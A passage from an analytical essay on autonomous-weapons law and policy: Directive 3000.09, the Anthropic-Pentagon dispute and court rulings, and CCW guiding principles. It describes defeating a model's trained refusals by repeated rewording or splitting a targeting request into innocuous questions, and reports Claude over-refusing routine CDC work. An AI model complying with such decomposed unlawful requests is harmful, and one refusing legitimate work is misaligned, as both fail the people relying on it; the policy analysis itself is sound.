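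The rule is also quite permissive when a person overrides a constraint. If the drone stops because soldiers are firing rockets from hospital grounds, "additional operator input" can be one operator's order to continue. The law of war still binds that operator, but the directive doesn't require a second signature or a list of the rules the attack would violate. Arkin's two-key override is much stricter. But the directive sets a minimum for every kind of weapon, and the department can require more for a drone that attacks near hospitals than for a gun that defends a ship.

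Following an instruction to "terminate" can itself be dangerous. A drone built to crash into its target still has to come down somewhere, and it might land on a roof with a live warhead. Its designers need to decide whether it returns, disarms itself or flies to an empty field, and the choice may depend on how much battery is left.

### When the radio link is jammed

If jamming cuts the link, L is false and the condition becomes

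continue ⇔ C

A drone that has lost its communications link can no longer receive instructions from its operator, so it must stop attacking if it cannot finish within its limits. If it can, it may continue, provided that its designers and the senior officials expected it to work without a link.

The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its communications link would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text drops this explicit requirement. The change probably matters little for a weapon that stays semi-autonomous, because attacking a target of its own choice would make it autonomous by definition, but the old wording was a clearer instruction to engineers.

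Drones with automatic terminal guidance, used in Ukraine, are an example of such a weapon that can continue an attack under jamming. A pilot steers the drone using its video feed, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The drone's software then tracks the vehicle's image and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. This is useful because jammers often protect the target itself, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends.

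The directive would treat such a drone as semi-autonomous, since it lists homing in on a selected target as a function that semi-autonomous weapons may have. A person has chosen this vehicle, and the software only finishes the attack. But nobody can call off the attack during the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers in 20 seconds. If the chance that civilians arrive is 1% a minute, as assumed earlier for a city, it is about 0.3% over those 20 seconds, compared with 18% over a 20-minute search without a link.

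These figures assume that the drone keeps following the right vehicle. If a truck passes behind some trees and an ambulance comes out, the software may follow the ambulance. The drone would then attack something no operator selected, without detecting that it had exceeded a limit. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone abandon the attack when the new image matches the old one poorly. This applies the duty to stop, and its success depends on a threshold much like τ in Arkin's governor.

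Other drones could look for a new target once the link fails. American policy would not forbid such a weapon, but it would require the senior review unless the Deputy Secretary waived it. A more cautious commander can make contact one of the limits, so that the drone breaks off its attack after, say, ten seconds without a signal. This would prevent long unsupervised searches, but many attacks would be abandoned.

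### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Before then, the policy had no fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the update was due in early September, but the 2023 text appears to remain the latest public version.

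CSIS also wants the department to treat the whole chain from sensors to weapons as a weapon system. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover headquarters software that recommends hundreds of targets a day, even though it covers each missile fired at those targets. If an officer approves the recommendations without checking them, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target.

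The armed forces are preparing for more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The guidance and the official's statement can both be true, because the guidance is partly about the future and the official was describing the present.

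On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command is still a proposal. But Directive 3000.09 leaves so much to senior officials that its effect will change if their main aim is to field autonomous weapons quickly.

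### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. A language model produces text and, with access to other software, can carry out tasks by itself. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

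Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasons, drawn from their emails and sworn statements.

Anthropic's main reason for its limit on weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake would be. He said that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. The company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its deeply held values. That objection might remain even if a better model could resolve the concern about reliability.

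The department's reason was that the military, not a private company, should decide how to fight. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In January he had ordered that AI service contracts allow "any lawful use". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that operations are at risk if a supplier can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to its use, even if the supplier means no harm.

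Each side has a reasonable point about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a general should not have to ask a company's permission during a battle. However, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the customer decide almost entirely on its own whether the AI is reliable enough. The department could answer that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests. Anthropic could answer that the department can waive the senior review and can also rewrite the directive, as it was soon ordered to do, while neither party can change a contract alone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have left the military with the final decision about its weapons.

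At the February meeting, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label the government has usually reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

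### The measures and the court rulings

Trump announced the government's response 73 minutes before the deadline. The main events so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk and bars military contractors from doing any business with it |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a risk under two procurement laws and notifies it |
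| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend one designation during the case |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California strikes down the other designation and blocks the wider bans |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation before it, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

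The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the penalties. She held that the department could choose any supplier it liked but had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Soon after the designation, the department was still negotiating with the company and wrote that "we are very close here".

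The judges in Washington were applying a different law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the restrictions could make Claude a risk. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the law as depending on the company's conduct, regardless of its motives.

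Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems closer to what people usually mean by sabotage, because a saboteur hides what he is doing and Anthropic put its limits in the contract. But a military planner may not care about the difference if the model fails to respond. The majority's argument is strongest if Claude could stop in the middle of an operation because of these restrictions.

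The two rulings coexist because they concern different laws. The Washington designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the department, while Lin's decision blocks the broader bans. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, but as of 20 November the court had not decided.

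### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department around the time of the designation and published some of the terms. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI's published clause resembles Anthropic's restriction, but what it forbids depends on what the other rules require. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not generally require human control of each attack. If the senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets, OpenAI's clause might not forbid its models from directing that weapon. Anthropic's clause would have forbidden this use of its models whatever the officials decided.

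OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on the weapons. That is an obstacle for a drone that has to work under jamming, because the drone could not reach the model. It is less of an obstacle to using a model in a data centre to send targets to weapons while their links still work.

### A contract, a trained refusal and a hard-coded block

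People who argue about AI "guardrails" often mean different things, and the legal dispute shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an officer wants a language model to choose vehicles for a group of armed drones and order the attacks. Three kinds of limit might stand in the way:

| Limit | How it works | What could happen when the officer tries |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | The customer promises not to use the model in this way | The model obeys, and the supplier can sue if it finds out |
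| Trained refusal | Training makes the model likely to decline such requests | The model probably declines, but different wording may get a different answer |
| Hard-coded block | A separate program rejects any order to fire that lacks a human approval code | The drones hold fire, unless someone changes or deceives the program |

Anthropic's two exceptions were contractual limits, unlike Arkin's ethical governor, which is a hard-coded block. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not affect the model.

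A contractual limit of this kind cannot shut a model down during a battle. Katsas's worry makes more sense for refusals trained into a model. But removing the clause would not have removed any refusals from Claude, and a supplier whose contracts contain no restrictions may also deliver a model that refuses at a bad moment. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unexpected refusals are the danger, the department should test every supplier's model for them.

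The government could reply that a company willing to insist on limits in a contract may also train them into its next model, and this is possible. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running in a national security system, so the company could not secretly change the model during an operation. It could deliver a new version that behaved differently, and the department would have to detect the difference before installing it. The directive already requires tests after changes to a weapon's software, and it would be prudent to do the same for a model that only advises a headquarters.

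The contract is the weakest protection in the field against a language model firing weapons. Its advantage over the others is that it can state a broad purpose, such as "no lethal autonomous warfare", and leave lawyers to argue about difficult cases afterwards, whereas a programmer who writes a block has to settle those cases beforehand.

### How far a trained refusal can be trusted

Training can make a model likely to refuse a request, but not certain to. According to the court's order, language models in general can depart from their trainers' goals, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A model might therefore carry out an unlawful request that it usually refuses, or refuse a lawful one.

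The second kind of error has happened in government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. An epidemiologist's routine questions about dangerous diseases would look alarming if a stranger asked them, and the model could not easily tell who was asking. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct a legitimate user, but not how often they would do so in a war.

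The same difficulty is worse for military requests, because their lawfulness depends on facts outside the conversation. "Plan an attack on the hospital" is usually unlawful, but it may be lawful if the hospital has lost its protection. An officer can also ask for an attack on "the building at these coordinates", and a model with no information that the building is a hospital has no reason to refuse. A test of openly criminal requests would be useful, but like Arkin's simulations it would rely on the machine already having the right description of the target.

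A useful test would pair requests that differ only in one legally important fact, such as whether the attacker gave a warning. It would report how often the model refuses the unlawful version and how often it refuses the lawful one. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure, but it would be useless to an army, and commanders would soon replace it.

Persistence is a further problem. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful request 95% of the time, and an officer rewords it 20 times. If each attempt were independent, the chance that the model complied at least once would be

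1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the model refused 99% of unlawful requests, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would still be about 18%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording for a good reason will probably refuse similar ones, but an officer who learns from each refusal may improve his chances. He could also divide the task into smaller questions, such as which buildings in a district are occupied at night, which have no air defences and which roads lead to them. None of these requests might look unlawful.

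A hard-coded block gives the same answer all 20 times if its inputs stay the same, so it is the better protection against an impatient officer, provided he cannot edit those inputs. It would not protect a building missing from the map, but a language model that had read the morning's messages about evacuated patients might notice the danger. The two could therefore work together. The model could object to an attack but never authorise one, and the block would check every order to fire.

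The department could also make repeated attempts harder to hide. Claude Gov's monitor already recorded a risk score for each prompt. If the army sent the high-scoring prompts to a military lawyer, the lawyer would see the officer's third rewording and could ask him why he wanted the attack.

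## The eleven guiding principles of 2019

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces. In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who include the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. None of them expressly requires anyone to supervise a weapon during an attack, and none contains the phrase "meaningful human control".

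### From ten principles to eleven

The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. After three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group agreed in 2017 that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that states remain responsible for deploying them, and that the talks should not hamper civilian research. All three points reappear in the principles.

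The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten "possible guiding principles", the first version of the 2019 principles. Many governments had wanted a treaty or at least a political declaration. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the talks, reported that the group rejected both options at 1:10 a.m. on a Saturday, after eight extra hours of discussion. Every government could accept the ten principles.

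In 2019 the group's chair, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, proposed several points as new principles. The group adopted only one, on "human-machine interaction". Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, reports that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any reference to "human control", particularly in this principle. Austria, Brazil, South Africa and others tried to restore the term to the group's report, but it was still missing when the last meeting ended at 3:08 a.m. The French objection was odd because the country's armed forces minister had said that year that France would not entrust life and death to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". Acheson was campaigning for a ban and is not a neutral witness, but the final text fits this account, since "interaction" doesn't commit a government to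 any particular amount of control.

The parties endorsed the list at their annual meeting that November. The United Nations' *Final report* (2019) gives the text in an annex, and in brief it runs as follows:

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones |
| (b) | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This covers the weapon's whole life cycle |
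| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use. It may take various forms at various stages, depending on the weapon and the context |
| (d) | There must be accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances |
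| (f) | States should consider security against theft, hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapon will spread or reach terrorists |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to help uphold IHL |
| (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as human-like |
| (j) | Talks and policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology |
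| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue |

Principle (h) is the most encouraging for engineers like Arkin, since a constraint that reliably stopped weapons from attacking hospitals would help an army to obey the law. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) attributes the principle mainly to the United States and objects that commanders can always comply with the law already, if necessary by not attacking. That is true, but a commander who obeys the law can still kill civilians by mistake, and a constraint might prevent some of these mistakes. Article 36 accepts that new technology could reduce the risk to civilians compared with existing weapons, which would have been a better wording for the principle.

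### The software cannot take the blame

Under principle (b), an army whose drone bombs a mapped hospital cannot end its inquiry by finding that the software permitted the attack. Because the principle covers the weapon's "entire life cycle", the inquiry extends to the people who wrote the software's rule on hospitals, approved it and launched the drone. The principle does not settle how much each of them is to blame.

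It also doesn't forbid relying on a built-in constraint. A commander may trust a drone's rule against attacking hospitals much as she trusts a bomb's fuse, provided that her trust is reasonable. If it is not, she cannot defend herself by saying that the rule should have prevented the attack.

Principle (i) applies only to the drafting of policy, but it is a useful warning against treating machines as people in a field where engineers call a running score "guilt" and describe weapons that refuse orders. According to Article 36, opponents of autonomous weapons make the same mistake when they object that machines cannot apply the rule of proportionality. That duty falls on people, so the relevant question is whether a commander who uses the machine can fulfil it.

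A drone that cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage may still be lawful to use if a person has weighed them and the facts have not changed since. A constraint that stops a drone from ever firing near a hospital is a precaution taken by people, not a sign that the drone itself follows the law. Someone still has to judge whether that precaution is enough for the particular attack.

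### Interaction and command without live supervision

Principle (c) comes closest to addressing supervision. The GGE had already listed the points at which people deal with a weapon: political direction, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, "use and abort", and assessment after use. A programmer writes a hospital rule during development, and a commander chooses the district at deployment. If these measures are enough to ensure lawful use, the principle does not require anyone to watch the attack.

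Governments disagree about what the law requires, and therefore about what principle (c) demands. A government that shares the ICRC's view of the duty to cancel unlawful attacks can read the principle as requiring live control whenever it is feasible. One that thinks limits set beforehand can be sufficient will not read it that way. The term "operational context" is equally open to interpretation. As Article 36 points out, it could mean the circumstances of one operation or merely that the weapon will be used at sea.

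The 2018 United Nations report has a more direct sentence about intervention, though it is not one of the principles. It states that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" if this is necessary to comply with IHL, and "to the extent possible or feasible". Because of the words "could" and "feasible", the sentence would hardly constrain an army whose drone had lost its radio link.

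The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) helps explain why the group went no further. Several delegations believed that control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted that many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time.

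Principle (d) uses the word "control" only in the phrase "command and control", the military term for the structure through which commanders give orders and receive reports. A jammed drone can still belong to such a structure, because an officer launched it under orders and has to account for the result.

The principle is stricter about overrides. If any soldier with a shared password could switch off the hospital rule, an investigator might never discover who had ordered the attack. Arkin's two-key procedure records the names of two people and what they agreed to. An army that built in constraints without such a record would find it hard to argue that it had ensured accountability.

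### Responsibility under existing law

The principles create no new offences or liabilities, so responsibility depends on existing law. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes that law in detail.

A state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, and for everything its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use. The GGE accepted the first of these rules by consensus in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). State responsibility can lead to reparations and does not require a conviction.

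A commander answers for her own decision to use the weapon, judged on the information available to her at the time. According to a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, the commander is accountable "in all cases" for authorising the release of a weapon. The first Additional Protocol also gives commanders duties concerning their subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a war crime for her to punish. Her responsibility depends instead on facts about her own conduct, such as where she sent the drone, what she knew of its faults and whether she could have recalled it.

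An operator is responsible for what he does within the authority of his job. If he sees that an attack will hit a hospital and has the power to stop it, he must not leave the decision to the software. He is much less responsible if the army has given him a status display but no means of stopping the weapon.

The American commentary also lists designers and developers, along with the officials who authorise a weapon's purchase or deployment. However, it makes them responsible for "decisions governed by IHL", and the rules on attacks mainly apply to the people who plan and carry them out. Those rules usually won't cover a programmer who makes an honest mistake a year before an attack. National law might hold the programmer's employer liable, but American weapons manufacturers have the liability protection that Cummings wants to end.

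An individual's legal responsibility can range from a reprimand for carelessness to a conviction for a war crime, which normally requires intent or knowledge. The United States insists that using a machine is no basis for excluding this responsibility. Under that position, a person can't escape responsibility just by blaming the drone, but can still argue that the fault was impossible to foresee.

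### A hospital rule that fails after an update

Suppose an army has 200 drones that hold fire within 500 metres of a mapped hospital. To save computing time, a contractor sends an update that makes the software search only the two-kilometre-wide map square that contains the target. A week later, a drone finds an armoured vehicle 60 metres from a mapped hospital, but the hospital is in the next square. The updated software misses the hospital, which the old version would have found, so the drone fires and the explosion kills four patients.

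The fault is easy to miss. If hospitals lie at random positions within the squares, about 20% of the area within 500 metres of a hospital falls in another square, where the rule no longer works. A contractor who tries ten random targets, each near a different hospital, has a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of getting the right result every time and missing the fault. With thirty targets, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A tester whose map has a single hospital in the middle of a square will never find the fault, however many targets he tries.

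The vehicle was a lawful target, so the main legal questions are whether the army took feasible precautions to protect the patients and whether it expected excessive harm. If nobody told the commander about the update, she had good reason to trust the rule, and a war crimes conviction is very unlikely. She might deserve a reprimand if her orders told her to rerun a test after each update and she skipped it. Her position would be much worse if she had read that another drone had fired beside a hospital since the update.

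An operator who saw a red cross on the roof in time should have stopped the attack. If the army had not assigned an operator, the principles provide no clear ground for criticising the lack of one, though the ICRC's reading of the duty to cancel attacks might.

The contractor's programmer made a mistake, which is not a war crime. But if a test had revealed the fault and a manager had released the update anyway, knowing that the army relied on the rule, the manager could face prosecution under national law, depending on the country.

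Whether the update must be reviewed depends on which text one follows. The GGE's 2018 report calls for a review when a modification "significantly changes the use" of a weapon, and a faster map search does not change what the drone is for. The American commentary recommends reviewing any weapon under modification to find out whether the change raises legal issues. This is a better standard for software, because a few lines of code can disable a constraint without altering the weapon's purpose. But a lawyer who was told only that the map search was faster would probably have approved the update, so the lawyer also needs to see what the testers tried.

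The state's responsibility may depend on how well the army tested the update. In the American view, unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not a violation of IHL "as such". If the army tested the update thoroughly and had no reason to expect the fault, there may have been no wrongful act, and the state may owe the families nothing under IHL. If the army installed the update on all 200 drones without testing it, it probably failed to take feasible precautions, and the state could be responsible even though nobody had committed a crime.

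The other 199 drones still have the fault. The American commentary recommends procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations. In this case, the report would have to reach every unit with the same software before its next launch. A commander who received the report and launched a drone anyway could no longer claim that she had reason to trust the rule.

### Guidance for further talks

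Governments affirmed the 2019 principles to guide the GGE's work, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", but do not sign or ratify them. The elements of 2026 have their own wording on responsibility. An army that skipped the risk assessment in principle (g) would not break a treaty by ignoring the principle itself, though it might break the existing law on precautions.

Other principles restate obligations that states already have. Principle (a) affirms that IHL applies, which no government in the talks had disputed, according to the organization Article 36. Principle (e), on the review of new weapons, comes from article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, which binds its parties. The United States is not a party and does not regard the article as customary law, but it conducts such reviews and considers them good practice.

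In 2019, France and Germany presented the list, with its text unchanged, as a political declaration of "11 Principles" through a group called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Article 36 suspected that this let them claim to have delivered the declaration they had promised. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition that wants a treaty, maintained that the principles were never meant to be an end in themselves.

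The campaigners are right about the status of the list, and its opening paragraph supports them. But the list still has some use, because a government that had agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines would be embarrassed to blame an attack on a hospital on the software alone.

### How governments interpreted the principles in 2020

The next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain how they would put the principles into practice. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations.

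The United States interpreted human-machine interaction as a way to make weapons carry out their commanders' intentions. It recommended thorough tests, trained operators, and displays that clearly show what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. With such a display, the Patriot's tactical director might have known that "ready" meant "fire".

On this interpretation, a weapon may attack targets that its operator did not know about when he activated it. The commander has to consider how reliably the weapon recognises military objectives, which civilians will be in the area while it operates, and how well any precautions work. Monitoring the weapon is one of the precautions that an attacker "may" take, along with warnings and self-destruct mechanisms. A drone with a well-tested hospital rule could therefore search without a supervisor, as long as the attack met the other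 requirements of IHL.

Many other governments had wanted more in the 2019 talks, arguing that lawful use requires meaningful human control. Some had called for direct control both in the design of a weapon and during its use. Sceptics answered that governments understood "human control" in too many ways, and that problems could arise even under full human control. In 1994, for example, American pilots shot down two of their own country's helicopters, but their mistake is hardly a reason to reduce human control.

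Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, an analysis of the 2020 commentaries, reports that the ability to contact, recall or supervise a weapon was a popular point among governments. It calls these features important but insufficient, and warns against relying on technical fixes, some of which do not exist yet. The Patriot accidents support this warning. Both crews could abort a missile in flight, but this ability was of little use because they did not realise they had made a mistake.

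According to Digital Watch, one possible basis for consensus in Kārkliņš's summary was that states must ensure that a weapon's commander or operator judges the circumstances of its use, partly through "constraints applied to the weapon system". On a generous reading, writing a hospital rule into the software would be one way of exercising human judgement. But the same sentence mentioned limits on the weapon's use and the interaction it requires with people, so a constraint might not have been enough by itself. The GGE could not agree on a substantive report, and the wording acquired no official status.

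Human Rights Watch (2020) reads the chair's paper on what the commentaries had in common as leaving the type and extent of human control to further work. The commentaries also don't necessarily bind their governments. *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles* (Government of Canada, 2022), for example, begins by reserving Canada's position in future discussions.

### Accountable without enough control

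The principles keep people responsible for outcomes without guaranteeing them the power to prevent those outcomes. An army could satisfy the wording by putting an operator in front of a screen and blaming him when something goes wrong. Article 36 describes a related danger for commanders. If the institution gives a weapon too much freedom to act, a commander may be accountable for the outcome because of her place in the chain of command, but not reasonably responsible for it. Article 36 worries that armies will gradually get used to this as they adopt more autonomous weapons.

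For example, an operator might supervise one drone that attacks every ten minutes. The army then assigns him twenty such drones, which together make 120 attacks an hour, so he has 30 seconds for each. If a faulty update makes one attack in a hundred unlawful, he has to catch more than one unlawful attack an hour, instead of one every 17 hours. His job and his place in the chain of command haven't changed, and neither principle (b) nor principle (d) explicitly requires the army to reduce his accountability.

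The Patriot's tactical director was in a somewhat similar position when an Army board recommended a reprimand, because others had made the decisions about training and launch arrangements.

The American commentary has a good reply to the charge that the principles create scapegoats. A person's responsibility depends on the authority of the job and the information available at the time. An operator who had 30 seconds and no sign of a hospital would not be guilty of a war crime, and the officer who assigned him twenty drones would have to answer for that decision. Article 36 partly agrees, since it takes principle (d) to imply that accountability gaps come from how people organise an army and not from the technology itself. Excusing operators altogether would not help either, because someone who answers for nothing has less reason to pay attention.

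This reply is convincing about criminal trials, where a court has to examine what the operator knew, but less so about reprimands and lost promotions, which an army can often impose without examining its own decisions so closely. It also leaves a problem for the patients' families, because if everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, nobody is guilty and the philosophers' responsibility gap remains.

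An army could address much of this before the weapon enters service. One named officer could accept responsibility for each software update and have the power to reject it. Another could answer for how many drones each operator supervises. The state could promise to compensate harmed civilians even if an inquiry found no individual at fault. The operator would then answer only for what he saw and had time to stop. The guiding principles permit all these measures but do not require any of them.

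## The elements agreed in Geneva in 2026

Under the 2019 principles, people are responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but the principles don't specify how much control those people must have. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) tried to answer more of that question. Its mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an international instrument without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The elements are therefore nonbinding material for a possible agreement.

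The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as governments objected. The last session officially ended on 4 September 2026. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site whose writer attended the talks for a peace group, reports that the parties kept negotiating behind closed doors until about three the next morning. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text.

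The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, differs in several ways from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weapon | A "functionally integrated" combination | A combination "operating together" |
| Loss of life | Not part of the basic definition | The weapon must be capable of attacks that cause it |
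| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", with a new sentence on what people must do |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Forbidden, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Deleted |

Much of the evidence about the negotiations comes from transcripts the UN makes with speech recognition software. They are not official records, so they are more reliable for a government's argument than for its exact words.

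### A definition based on what the weapon can do

Paragraph 25 of the report covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Before the parties adopted the paragraph, the chair, in den Bosch, said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that the group had not accepted proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or main function. On this reading, a Patriot battery seems to count even when its crew authorises each launch, because it could fire without them. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, exempts a weapon that can select its own targets from senior review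 if the Pentagon intends to use it only semi-autonomously. The chair's reading is harder to evade, but it covers so many existing weapons that governments will probably ask for exceptions.

The definition excludes machines that attack a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. OhmyNews reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that a specific group could mean everyone who matched a profile, such as wearing a uniform or carrying a weapon, and that the definition would then not cover a machine that attacks such people. OhmyNews adds that a farmer in a khaki shirt with a long tool might also match the profile.

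The old word order remains, but In den Bosch addressed most of the worry about it in a statement. He said that a "specific group" means something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified, not a category within which the machine chooses, such as "anyone carrying a rifle". His statement is only in the record of a meeting, though, so a government could still argue from the paragraph alone.

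Sari focuses on the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". The old wording covered only components that the weapon needs in order to work. It would not have covered a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told the group that the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, and thinks that sensors and computers far from the weapon may now count as parts of it and need legal review.

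The looser wording might be an improvement for built-in constraints. A drone might, for example, get its map of hospitals from a server at headquarters. The drone can fire without the map, so under the old wording the server resembles the weather station, and a lawyer could approve the drone without asking how anyone updates the map. Under the new wording, the server and the drone operate together, which gives the lawyer a reason to examine both.

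### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. The United States had objected earlier in 2025 that this was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States also opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package" because that left more room for different interpretations. At the last session the chair proposed "control and human judgement". According to OhmyNews, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported putting control first, while Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the old order.

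The word order matters mainly because it changes which nouns "human" describes. The adjective can apply to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only to "judgement" in "control and human judgement", so a reader may wonder whether the control has to be human.

Egypt reportedly objected that control has meaning only if judgement comes before it. If control came first, a state might claim to comply merely by fitting safeguards to the machine. A rule in a drone's software against attacking hospitals is one such safeguard. Pakistan made a similar point in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that people always set the area, the duration and the type of target, so a text that calls the judgement human but not the control suggests that a machine could control itself.

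The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that armed forces need. Other controls apply to equipment or to the organisation that uses it, and focusing too much on one person at one moment could mean overlooking them. The delegate said that judgement must stay human and that measures of control then put it into effect. This describes military practice well, since a geographic limit in a drone's software still restricts the drone after its operator loses contact. But it is a poor argument for reversing the words, because judgement also comes before control in the British account.

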